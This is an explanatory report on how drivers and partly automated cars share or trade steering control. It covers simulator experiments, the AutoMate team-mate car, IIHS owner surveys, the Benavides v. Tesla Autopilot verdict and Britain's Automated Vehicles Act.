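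Each person drove once manually, four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. In traded control, a light push on the wheel switched off the automation's steering, which began to return one second after the driver stopped pushing. During every automated drive, the automation failed without alerting the driver and steered toward a motorcycle. The researchers had warned participants that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene.

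The differences below are in standard deviations, which express a gap relative to the usual spread of the data.

| Measure | Result with shared control, compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Strongest push on the wheel | Weaker by 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer by 0.35 |
| Number of interventions | Higher by 1.37 |
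| Opposing forces on the wheel | No clear difference |
| Smoothness of the car's path | No clear difference |

Shared control therefore left somewhat more room for error and required less force. The evidence for the extra time was weaker than the evidence for the other three differences. Some of the gap in reaction time may also come from how it was measured. In both modes, George and colleagues started the clock when the automation began its faulty maneuver, but they stopped it at the first opposing forces in shared control and at the shift of authority in traded control. They also counted interventions differently in the two modes.

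Drivers also gave shared control higher ratings for having enough control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. In both modes, drivers gave high ratings for their responsibility for a car that was about to hit a motorcyclist, and these ratings did not differ clearly between modes.

The less the driver and motor pushed against each other, the more drivers felt that the car understood their intentions, although the automation followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to them. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure also tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make the driver feel more influential. Whatever the explanation, these results are evidence that how much control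 drivers feel is a poor measure of how much they have.

Some of the drivers' comments reflect the zero-sum view. In either mode, when the wheel pushed against their intentions, some felt control was being taken away rather than shared. One driver felt less responsible in shared control because the motor seemed to force certain moves.

The traded-control design gave no warning sounds or requests to take over, so a good commercial system might have narrowed the gap. Like both of Bhardwaj's experiments, this one fixed the speed, so drivers could not brake. Braking is often the simplest way to respond when a car is steering toward an obstacle, and it would end many conflicts over steering.

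### The Delft debate

De Winter and Abbink argued about these issues in front of students at Delft for about ten years before they published the debate with Petermeijer. They report that the students were somewhat surprised two academics could disagree so much.

Abbink's argument for shared control starts from the driver's responsibility to be ready to correct errors at any moment in a partly automated car. Traded control instead turns drivers into passive monitors, which Hancock also warned about. Pilots cope with traded control because they have long training, strict procedures, a colleague in the next seat and usually more time, all of which ordinary drivers lack.

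Abbink sees the main benefit of haptic shared control as keeping the driver steering, and so able to catch errors. The small improvements in lane-keeping are a bonus. However, once automation is reliable enough for carmakers to accept responsibility while it is active, Abbink considers traded control the best solution.

De Winter calls shared control an oxymoron. Keeping a human in the loop preserves the human error that automation was supposed to remove. It also adds conflicts over the wheel, which even software that predicts the driver's intentions cannot entirely prevent. Drivers also cannot always feel whether the system is on, because the motor applies little force when they are already following its path.

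De Winter also thinks Abbink gives too much weight to rare failures. The 2008 result required the automation to fail completely at about the worst possible moment. Serious failures on real roads are uncommon, and investigators study them so that engineers can prevent similar ones, as in aviation. De Winter thinks the proper comparison is between the crashes that traded control causes and those it prevents.

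The experiments partly support both sides. In emergency steering, drivers collided even when the automation was correct, which confirms De Winter's point that a human in the loop can spoil a good maneuver. But "oxymoron" is too strong, because in *Who's the Boss?* sharing reduced collisions from 20 percent of obstacles to less than 2 percent. George and colleagues support Abbink's claim that sharing keeps drivers ready, but only over drives of less than two minutes. Petermeijer points out that after long use, drivers might keep their hands on the wheel but stop paying attention.

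Petermeijer also rejects De Winter's appeal to the share of accidents that statistics attribute to human error. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so a car that works as designed cannot be blamed, even if its design contributed to the accident.

### Does the answer depend on the environment?

Petermeijer proposes that the best arrangement depends on how complex the environment is. On a simple road such as a highway, automation can detect problems early and give the driver plenty of notice, so traded control works well. Petermeijer cites Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, which at the time worked only on certain highways at up to 60 kilometers per hour and gave drivers 10 seconds to take over. In moderately complex surroundings, the automation's limits are harder to predict, and a driver who is already steering can correct errors as they occur. In dense city traffic, manual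 driving would have to replace even shared control.

De Winter and Abbink can both accept much of this, since they mainly disagree about how soon automation will handle complex roads. But the proposal is a hypothesis, because Petermeijer drew the performance curves by judgment and none of the experiments above varied complexity while keeping the automation the same.

Complexity also depends on what the automation can do. Petermeijer expects traded control to suit a wider range of situations as the technology improves. Driverless taxis already operate on city streets that the original sketch would have left to human drivers, so a road's appearance doesn't reliably show which arrangement suits it.

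The time available for a correction may be a better guide, and it is easier to measure. When drivers had about one second, they mostly interfered with correct automation and often failed to stop it when it was wrong. With four seconds, they corrected most errors under both shared control and Autopilot. With five to seven seconds, steering assistance still improved takeovers. These results come from different tasks, speeds and simulators, so they suggest an order rather than exact boundaries. A direct test would give the same drivers the same automation and vary only the warning time.

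## The car designed as a team-mate

In the experiments on shared steering, driver and automation usually had only seconds to settle a disagreement. A car that can predict where it will need help has more time, and can ask the driver a question instead of pushing on the wheel. Engineers and psychologists in AutoMate, an EU-funded project, set out to build such a car, which they called the TeamMate car. It comes close to the partner Hancock had in mind.

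### What AutoMate built

The AutoMate project aimed to change drivers' roles rather than eliminate drivers, according to its coordinator, Andreas Luedtke, in *Human + machine capacity = safer and more efficient driving*, an article on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The project planned three demonstrators, using simulators and real vehicles. In some scenarios the driver needed the automation's support, and in others the automation reached its limits and needed the driver's. Control of all or part of the driving task could pass between them, and the automation could also learn from the driver.

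To divide the work sensibly, the car needs to estimate what the driver is able to do. CORDIS describes a driver model built on dynamic Bayesian networks, which combine uncertain evidence over time. A monitoring system supplies evidence of distraction and drowsiness. An example with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose a driver is distracted 10 percent of the time. In any short interval, a distracted driver has a 60 percent chance of looking away from the road for two seconds, and an attentive driver has a 5 percent chance. After one such look, the probability that the driver is distracted is:

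(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.57

A second long look would raise it to 94 percent if the driver's state had not changed in between. That would be a good reason for the car not to rely on the driver for help. AutoMate's model also recalibrated itself to the individual driver during the drive.

The project also changed how the car assesses risk. Conventional methods check whether one planned path is likely to end in a collision, which is enough when the automation does all the driving. AutoMate calculated corridors of safe actions, because a driver who takes over part of the task may choose a different path from the one the computer planned. The display showed these corridors and their limits, and marked places farther along the route where the car might request support. The team also planned to add explanations of the car's actions, tailored to each driver.

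If the car only needs someone to look past a tractor, the driver can tell it what they see without touching the wheel. This is not shared control by de Winter and colleagues' strict definition, because the driver and the car are doing different tasks. Hancock pairs "mutuality and sharing", but a car can depend on its driver's help without sharing the steering.

The published evaluations mostly concern how people used and rated the system. One simulator experiment suggested that the team concept can increase trust in the automation and, in specific conditions, improve efficiency. Ulm University's dataset *3rd cycle evaluation experiment ULM sim AutoMate* (2019), which covers the final version, contains simulator logs from 18 people and their ratings of two systems. A sample of that size can reveal problems with a display, but it can't show whether the car would prevent crashes. Higher trust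 is also useful only if the system deserves it. The *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018) from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, therefore recommends *calibrated* trust.

### Helping a car to overtake

Researchers at Ulm studied one kind of request for help more closely in KoFFI, a separate German project. *Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem of an automated car whose sensors cannot see past the vehicle in front. The car could stay behind or hand the whole task back to the driver. The researchers tried a third option, in which the driver decides when to overtake and the car carries out the maneuver.

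According to Innovation Origins' *Autonomous cars* (2019), the simulated car traveled at around 100 kilometers per hour on a two-lane country road and had to pass cars doing around 70. If it needs to gain 50 meters on the slower car, including the length of both vehicles and the gaps before and after, passing takes 6 seconds. The overtaking car covers 167 meters in that time, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed, so the driver has to be sure that the opposite lane is clear for well over 300 meters.

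The researchers compared two kinds of button. With "click", one press started the maneuver and a second canceled it. With "hold", the driver had to keep pressing until the car had finished changing lanes. Many participants thought "hold" was safer because they could stop more quickly, but found "click" more practical. After a click, the car continues unless the driver objects, as in the command by negation that Hancock doubted would work on the road, whereas "hold" requires the driver's active consent throughout the maneuver.

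Many participants preferred this cooperation to overtaking manually, but they often forgot to check the mirror, and heavily distracted drivers could not always cope. The researchers recommended that the car remind drivers to look behind and, if necessary, warn them of traffic there. The driver and the car would then each cover a gap in what the other can see. The driver would still make the tactical decision to overtake but leave the operational work of steering and accelerating to the car, which could pass vehicles it would otherwise have to follow.

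The gain depends on the driver having a better view than the car. In this experiment, the car followed the one ahead so closely that the driver's view was restricted too. Pichen and colleagues suggest a "sneak peek" function, which would let the driver shift the car sideways while deciding. They consider this kind of cooperation feasible and comfortable in non-critical situations, and note that it does not depend on manual driving skills that may have faded.

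Drivers may also approve a maneuver too readily when they don't have to perform it. Leitner, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that drivers chose to overtake more often, and decided faster, when the automation carried out the maneuver, although they took longer when the situation was more critical. They may have decided faster because the task was easier or because they checked less. In an earlier simulator study at Ulm, 32 people handled every situation safely and reported that they had assessed each one before choosing what the car should do. Their reports are encouraging, but drivers who forget to check the mirror may also believe they have assessed the situation.

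Drivers do not always want to take part in driving. In a simulator study of five city situations that the automation could not handle alone, people found it more comfortable and less demanding to be less involved, but they preferred to be more involved when a situation seemed less safe. This creates a problem for designers, because a driver who has been enjoying being less involved may know little about the traffic when they want to become more involved.

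### What a team-mate has to do

In a 2004 article, Gary Klein and colleagues set out the best-known requirements for making automation a "team player". Team members must be able to predict one another's actions and direct one another as conditions change. They also need common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that each can rely on the others to have. Klein and colleagues call the agreement underlying all this a *basic compact*. It is usually unspoken, and it commits members to work toward shared goals, put those goals ahead of some private ones, and give notice before dropping out.

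A silent failure breaks this compact because the automation stops doing its part without the driver knowing. A computer cannot commit to something as a person can, but engineers can make sure the car alerts the driver to every failure they can detect.

Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned similar ideas into a design method, *coactive design*, in 2014. They start from interdependence, or how each party's work relies on the other's. A designer lists the abilities a task requires and asks, for each ability, whether the person and the machine can each manage alone, can manage but not reliably, need help, or cannot contribute. The designer then makes sure that the two can observe, predict and direct each other wherever one relies on the other. The table applies a simplified version to the overtaking problem.

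| Ability | Car | Driver | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the oncoming lane | Needs help when a vehicle blocks its sensors | Can do it, but unreliably when distracted | A request that explains what the car cannot see |
| Check for traffic behind | Can do it | Can do it, but often forgets | A warning before the maneuver starts |
| Steer and accelerate | Can do it | Can do it | A display of what the car is about to do |
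| Abandon the maneuver | Can do it if it detects the danger | Can do it if they are watching | A cancel button that works at once |

Johnson and colleagues distinguish dependence that a task requires from dependence that only improves the result, and the SAE scale includes neither kind. The first row shows required dependence, because the car cannot proceed safely without the driver. In the second row, the driver could manage without the warning but will do better with it.

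The TeamMate car meets more of these requirements than ordinary assistance systems do:

| Requirement | Adaptive cruise control | Motorized steering wheel | TeamMate car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver can predict the automation | Usually, but may not know which hazards it will miss | Can feel where it is steering | Can see safe corridors and places where it may need help |
| The automation can predict the driver | No | Only if engineers add a driver model | Estimates the driver's state, behavior and intentions |
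| The driver can direct the automation | Sets the speed and gap, or switches it off | Pushes against the motor | Can supply help or take over subtasks |
| The automation can direct the driver | At most, gives an alert | Pushes against the driver's hands | Requests support |
| They share a goal | The speed and gap that the driver chose | Only if both prefer the same path | A safe, efficient and comfortable trip |

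The hardest requirement to meet is that driver and car can each predict what the other will do. Carsten and Martens (2018) warn in *How can humans understand their automated cars?* that without mutual understanding, driver and car will misread each other's intentions and actions. AutoMate worked on the car's ability to predict the driver. Yan and colleagues (2019) found in *Investigating Initial Driver Intention on Overtaking on Rural Roads* that the speed of the vehicle ahead affected whether drivers initially intended to pass, and that drivers took longer to overtake when there were more oncoming vehicles. A car could use such patterns to predict that its driver wants to overtake before the driver begins to steer.

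But as a car gets better at predicting its driver, it can become harder for the driver to predict. Klein and colleagues point out that a machine becomes less predictable as it becomes more adaptable. The TeamMate car learned from the driver's style, so it might take the same bend differently in March and in June. A driver still learning how the car behaves would be trying to predict something that is changing in response to them. Two people who share a car would have an additional problem if it did not identify which of them was driving.

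The team's shared goal also combines aims that can conflict. CORDIS defines it as driving "safely, efficiently and comfortably from A to B", but behind a slow truck, efficiency favors overtaking and safety may favor waiting. Two friends on a road trip could discuss whether being late justified the risk. When the car is the team-mate, engineers decide in advance how much weight each aim has, so the driver's hurry counts only if they allow for it.

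Meeting the requirements also does not guarantee safety. Emergency braking would score poorly in the table, because drivers seldom know when it will act and it brakes without their input, yet it roughly halves rear-end crashes. The requirements apply best to tasks that last long enough for the parties to adjust to each other. Even for these tasks, designers have no accepted way to measure how well driver and car cooperate. Petermeijer, Tinga and colleagues (2021) noted the lack of a structured method in *What makes a good team?* and proposed seven dimensions drawn from published research and focus groups.

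### When one of them is unavailable

In a simulator study, Maya Luster and Brandon Pitts of Purdue University let both the driver and the car announce that they were busy, as a human team-mate can. Their paper *Is My Car My Teammate?* appears to describe the same experiment as *Investigating the Effects of Driver-Vehicle Availability in Human-Autonomous Vehicle Teaming (HAVT)* (2025). Both report 14 participants and their results match, so they should not count as two independent findings.

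Participants commuted in a Level 3 car on a three-lane highway with several construction sites, some with workers present. The car drove while the driver edited a document for work. Occasionally, the car displayed a question about possible dangers ahead, and the driver answered on a touchscreen. If the driver had not answered by the time the car reached a set distance from the site, the automation made the decision. In one condition, both the driver and the car were available. In another, dense fog degraded the car's sensors and made the car unavailable. In the third, drivers used the touchscreen to declare themselves unavailable at times the researchers chose.

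People felt most like part of a team when the car asked for their input (11 of 14 participants, or 79 percent). Eight (57 percent) felt that way when they could work uninterrupted. Drivers completed more of their office work, and did it more accurately, when they had signaled that they were unavailable.

The drivers' answers about the road were 93 percent accurate, but the car received their input in time in only 64 percent of cases. In the other 36 percent, a driver could feel like a useful member of the team without affecting what the car did. This is a particular danger when designing for a sense of teamwork, because a question may make the driver feel involved even if it arrives too late to answer.

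When the car was unavailable, drivers took control 45 percent of the time, which they saw as stepping in to help rather than as a failure. The researchers counted these takeovers as voluntary. An unavailable colleague has usually stopped working, but a car at highway speed cannot simply stop participating. On a real road, a driver who learns that the car is "unavailable" therefore needs to know whether it is still steering and whether they must take over.

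The results are preliminary. The participants were 26 years old on average, only two of the 14 were women, and the researchers reported percentages without statistical tests. Trust rose by only 4.6 percent over the session.

The experiment also left out the case in which neither the driver nor the automation is available, such as a drowsy driver in dense fog. *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, a paper from Delft University of Technology's repository, proposes a "mediator approach" that considers the fitness of both. Fitness is not zero-sum, because fog can impair the car's sensors without making the driver more alert. If both are unfit to drive, moving control between them does not help, and the car needs a way to stop safely.

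### Team-mate, tool or surrogate

Hancock says we can think of automation as a surrogate or as a team-mate. Shneiderman agrees that more automation need not mean less human control, but argues that computers should be powerful tools. He writes that they "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and names Johnson and colleagues as the people who suggest otherwise. Someone can therefore reject the zero-sum view without accepting the idea of automation as a team-mate. Stability control supports Shneiderman's position because it increases what the driver can do with the car, and we can explain how without thinking of it as a partner.

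Shneiderman's objection rests partly on the differences between people and computers. A designer who imitates a human colleague may overlook what computers do better than people, such as combining data from many sensors or showing a lot of information at once. A car might, for example, give the driver a clear view of the traffic behind instead of talking about it. Shneiderman also questions IBM's advice that a system should "endear itself to the user", because users who like a machine still need to be able to predict and control it.

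The other part of the objection concerns responsibility, which Shneiderman wants designers to assign clearly to people. OFFIS, a research institute in Oldenburg, describes the driver and automation in AutoMate as team members who are *both* responsible for the safety of driving. Software can perform a safety function, but it cannot pay damages or lose a license, so if "the automation" is responsible, someone still has to determine which company or person answers for it.

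Defenders of teaming can reply that they do not claim machines are like people or equal to them. Coactive design starts from the differences between people and machines, because neither would need the other if they had the same abilities. Members of a team can also have unequal authority, as when a surgeon has the final word in an operating room. MITRE's guide to human–machine teaming has a section on the human operator's privilege over control of the system.

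They can add that "tool" is a poor description of a machine that acts on its own initiative. A carpenter doesn't have to work out what a hammer will do next, and the hammer works the same way whether or not the carpenter is paying attention. But a car that may need help in 20 seconds must allow for what the driver is doing, and the driver must know what the car will do if no help comes. These dependencies exist even if we call the car a tool, and designers who think only about commands and responses may miss them.

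This is a good argument for using the methods of teaming research, but a weaker one for calling the car a team-mate. Shneiderman's design rules already include a continuous display of relevant objects and actions, feedback on each action, and reversible actions. The "allow overtaking" button follows these rules about as well as an elevator button does. Tools can also respond to the user's condition, as an ignition interlock does.

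Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, call the dispute "quite sterile" and propose a "sidekick" that anticipates its user's needs without getting in the way. It takes the initiative like a team-mate but leaves the user in charge, like a tool, and users can turn its help on or off. Bruni's employer, Aptima, owns the trademark on the name. The paper's examples come from intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defense, and it leaves a comparison with rival frameworks to future work.

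The framings do lead to different designs when applied consistently. The table compares them for a car stuck behind a slow truck.

| Design choice | Surrogate | Team-mate | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can suggest overtaking | The car | Either | The driver |
| Who decides | The car | Whoever is better placed, or both together | The driver |
| What the car needs to know about the person | Their destination | Their attention, intentions and habits | Their command, and perhaps whether they are fit to give it |
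| How its behavior changes over time | The developer updates it | It also learns from this driver | The driver changes the settings |
| What happens if the driver does not respond | The car carries on, since it needs no response | The car may decide for itself | The car stays behind the truck |

A driverless taxi fits the surrogate column, while cars with drivers can mix the tool and team-mate columns. The Purdue car behaved like a team-mate when it got no answer and made its own decision. The Ulm car was more like a tool, because its "hold" button required the driver's continuous consent to complete the lane change.

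An experiment could test these choices separately by comparing versions of the same car with and without learning, or by changing only what happens when the driver fails to answer. AutoMate introduced its driver model, learning, corridors and new display as parts of one concept, so comparing the complete TeamMate car with an ordinary automated car cannot show which parts helped. If most of the benefit came from displaying trouble spots ahead, a carmaker could include that display in a car that doesn't model its driver.

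## Partly automated cars on sale: who steers and who is blamed

Carmakers have sold millions of cars with partial automation (Level 2), which the driver must supervise, without waiting for researchers to settle how a driver and a car should cooperate. Whether steering is shared or traded depends on how the lane centering responds when the driver turns the wheel, and this varies between cars.

### Two responses to the driver's steering

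Suppose a driver is about to pass a truck and moves toward the far side of the lane to leave it more room. In a car with *cooperative steering*, the lane centering stays on while the driver steers within the lane. The driver and the system share control, and the driver can feel the motor's small corrections through the wheel. In a noncooperative car, the same movement switches the lane centering off, so control is traded.

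Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, an IIHS study, classified four systems as they worked in 2023 and early 2024:

| System | Lane centering when the driver steers within the lane | Hands-free driving |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | On certain roads |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | No |
| General Motors (GM) Super Cruise | Switches off, and returns only after the driver re-centers the car | On certain roads |
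| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off | No |

Carmakers can change this behavior between model years or with a software update, so the table may not describe a car bought today.

The usual argument for the noncooperative design is that it avoids *mode confusion*, in which a driver mistakes one operating state for another. For example, a driver who thinks the system is off may be surprised when it moves the wheel. The argument for cooperation is that a driver who is already steering can correct an error sooner. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with their hands on the wheel responded faster and made smaller corrections.

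Some systems stay on when the driver steers but resist so strongly that drivers complain of fighting them, so staying on is not enough to make a system cooperative. To address this, some carmakers start with high resistance and reduce it rapidly as the driver keeps turning. In the spring model of the steering wheel, this means lowering the motor's stiffness once the driver's intention is clear.

### What owners believed and what they said they would do

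Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners, about 315 for each make, who drove at least once a week and used their system at least sometimes. To show that they knew the system, owners had to find three pieces of information in a picture of its display. Another 1,491 people failed this test.

The owners then watched a driver move gently from one side of a lane to the other, and said how their own system would respond. Most owners of each make said it would stay on, which was wrong for Tesla and GM. Only a small minority in any group thought their system would switch off completely. The noncooperative design had not made it clear to these owners who was steering. A Tesla owner who nudged the wheel and then relaxed, believing that lane centering had stayed on, would have the very confusion the design is supposed to prevent.

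Owners were also unsure whether they could take their hands off the wheel. Among those whose systems required hands on the wheel, 45 percent of Tesla owners and 38 percent of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. Among those with hands-free systems, 59 percent of GM owners and 46 percent of Ford owners thought their cars were *not* designed for extended hands-free driving.

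The owners then watched three videos, filmed on a Virginia interstate from a car of the same make as theirs. In the first, the road was empty. In the second, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer that stayed right on the line between the lanes. In the third, the trailer first swerved in and out of its lane. The table shows the percentage of owners who said they would steer to one side of their lane, with the system on and without it.

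| Situation | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, system on | 11 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| Empty road, no system | 16 | 19 | 27 | 29 |
| Trailer on the line, system on | 27 | 33 | 39 | 37 |
| Trailer on the line, no system | 46 | 50 | 40 | 56 |
| Swerving trailer, system on | 33 | 33 | 44 | 41 |
| Swerving trailer, no system | 48 | 45 | 43 | 54 |

After adjusting for what people would do without the system, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of cooperative systems were 36 percent more likely to steer to one side on the empty road, 26 percent with the trailer on the line, and 29 percent with the swerving trailer. They conclude that cooperative steering may help keep drivers engaged.

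Results differed between Ford and Nissan owners, although both makes' systems were cooperative. Ford owners were about as willing to move away from the trailer with the system on as without it. When the trailer was on the line, Nissan owners were 19 percentage points less willing to move away with the system on than without it, the same drop as among Tesla owners. If cooperative steering were the main reason drivers stayed involved, Nissan owners should have responded more like Ford owners. Something else about Ford's system or its buyers may explain part of the overall result.

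Owners of cooperative systems were also less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel near the trailer, by 40 percent in the second video and 48 percent in the third. These are large relative differences between small percentages. With the swerving trailer, about 10 percent of Tesla and GM owners said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with about 5 percent of Ford and Nissan owners.

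Most owners cannot say which design they have, so it is odd that the design should affect them. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the influence is largely implicit, and that drivers pick up a habit of steering without working out how the system responds. But people who like to steer may also choose different cars, and the study only partly adjusted for this. Participants also did not drive in the study, but watched a video and said what they would do.

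Few owners wanted the partnership that Hancock describes, even though cooperative steering gives drivers more scope to act. Between 66 and 76 percent of owners in each group preferred to let the system steer, and only 13 to 18 percent preferred to be involved.

### Engagement and crashes

Drivers tend to become less attentive as they get used to partial automation. In a 2021 study by Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS, volunteers drove a Volvo with lane centering for four weeks. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as at the start.

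Researchers have not shown that partial automation prevents enough crashes to make up for those the inattention causes. In 2024 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared the crash rates of cars with and without partial automation and found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. The comparison is difficult because cars with partial automation usually also have emergency braking and lane departure prevention, which address the same kinds of highway crash. IIHS president David Harkey said of partial automation that there was "little evidence it makes driving safer", according to Automotive Fleet's *Automated Driving Systems Get Poor Marks in New Ratings System* (2024).

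NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, a summary of its investigation of about two million Teslas, lists 467 crashes and 14 deaths. These counts explain why the US regulator was concerned about driver engagement, but without miles driven and a suitable comparison group, they cannot show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less common. The agency concluded that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls" with "high control authority". The system steered firmly and was easy to switch on, which encouraged drivers to rely on it, but it did little to make sure they were watching the road.

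### What safety ratings and rules ask of the steering

IIHS has tried to encourage better designs through ratings. Its test protocol for partial automation has a criterion for cooperative steering and others for features such as cruise control that resumes by itself. To do well, a system must not discourage the driver from steering. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that IIHS rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor, two marginal and one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable.

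These ratings do not count toward the institute's best-known award, Top Safety Pick+. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the 2026 requirements, which cover crash tests, headlights and front crash prevention. A car can therefore win the award regardless of how its lane centering responds when the driver steers.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, grades assisted driving partly on what it calls driving collaboration. This category rewards systems that neither resist nor switch off when the driver steers around something in the lane, such as a pothole. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024 and applies in European countries, requires Level 2 systems to check that the driver is engaged and to let the driver override them. The United States has no comparable federal standard for Level 2 steering, so American carmakers can choose either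 design.

American authorities have been more active on the names carmakers give their systems. NHTSA criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that drivers are not in control, and noted that other carmakers use words like "assist", which imply that driver and automation work together. In February 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Tesla had stopped using the Autopilot brand in the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). By doing so, Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars there.

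### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami had to decide what a driver's supervision and a carmaker's design each contributed to a fatal crash. The facts below come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which sets out what both sides accepted before the trial.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62 (about 100 kilometers per hour), while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and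 Angulo was severely injured.

The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn McGee about them. Autopilot shut down and displayed an alert about 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 46 meters from the Tahoe. Even if McGee had immediately braked at 8 meters per second squared, the limit assumed earlier for a car's grip, he would have needed 48 meters to stop.

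McGee would have had plenty of time if he had been looking. He admitted he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. The plaintiffs' own expert agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

The plaintiffs' case depended mainly on what Tesla had done earlier. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-centering feature, was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a rural two-lane road. Autopilot had shut him out for inattentive driving 23 times in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but he expected it to stop for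 a parked car.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) says that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that his phone might have distracted McGee even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars without it.

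On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million (Reuters, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee was not a defendant and did not have to pay his share under the verdict, though he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla therefore owes about 74 percent of the total damages, although the jury assigned it 33 percent of the fault.

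The amount Tesla owes is still in dispute. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits it to $172 million, which the plaintiffs deny, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court. A manufacturers' association supported Tesla in an August brief, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court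 to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Tesla also argues more broadly that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. Such emboldening is behavioral adaptation, as with the Munich taxi drivers and their anti-lock brakes. The argument would hold for stability control, which reduced fatal crashes even after any adaptation. It is weaker for partial automation, because nobody has shown a comparable overall benefit.

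### Does control add up to 100 percent?

The jury's shares of fault were zero-sum, but an injury can have several legal causes as long as each is substantial, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained when it refused to end the case before trial. McGee's inattention could therefore be a cause of the crash without making Tesla's design less of a cause.

Control, meaning the ability to prevent the crash, is more like causation than fault. Suppose McGee would have had a 99 percent chance of avoiding the Tahoe if he had been looking at the road, and a lasting suspension from Autopilot would have had a 60 percent chance of preventing the crash. (Both numbers are invented, although one of the plaintiffs' experts thought the stricter suspension policy Tesla adopted in a later recall would "probably" have prevented it.) The two chances add up to 159 percent. If a bridge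 collapsed under an attentive driver in a well-designed car, the driver's and carmaker's chances of preventing the crash could add up to nearly zero.

McGee and Tesla also had control at different times. Tesla could act when it designed the software and during the months when McGee accumulated strikeouts, but its employees could do nothing in the last five seconds, when McGee still could. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to highways without reducing McGee's ability to look up and brake, though he would have lost the choice of using it on that road.

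In the final moments, McGee was setting the speed and the car was steering, but neither responded to the stop sign. By pressing the accelerator, he had also overridden the cruise control's braking, and the display had notified him of this about a minute before the crash. The two sides still disagreed about whether this had disabled emergency braking as well. Either way, driver and car together did worse than an attentive driver would have done alone.

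### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In some criminal cases, British law will move responsibility at a defined moment instead of dividing fault between driver and carmaker. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the government has aimed to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act lets the government authorize a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene.

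While an authorized system is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors generally cannot charge them with an offense that arises from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. If the car issues a demand to take over, the person has a set period to respond, after which the immunity ends.

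Compensation is handled separately. Under a 2018 Act, when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Unlike the plaintiffs in Miami, the victim doesn't have to prove a defect in the software first.

None of this would have helped McGee, because Autopilot required him to monitor the road and he would therefore have counted as an ordinary driver under the Act. The provision most relevant to his case bans marketing that could confuse people into thinking that an unauthorized car can drive itself.

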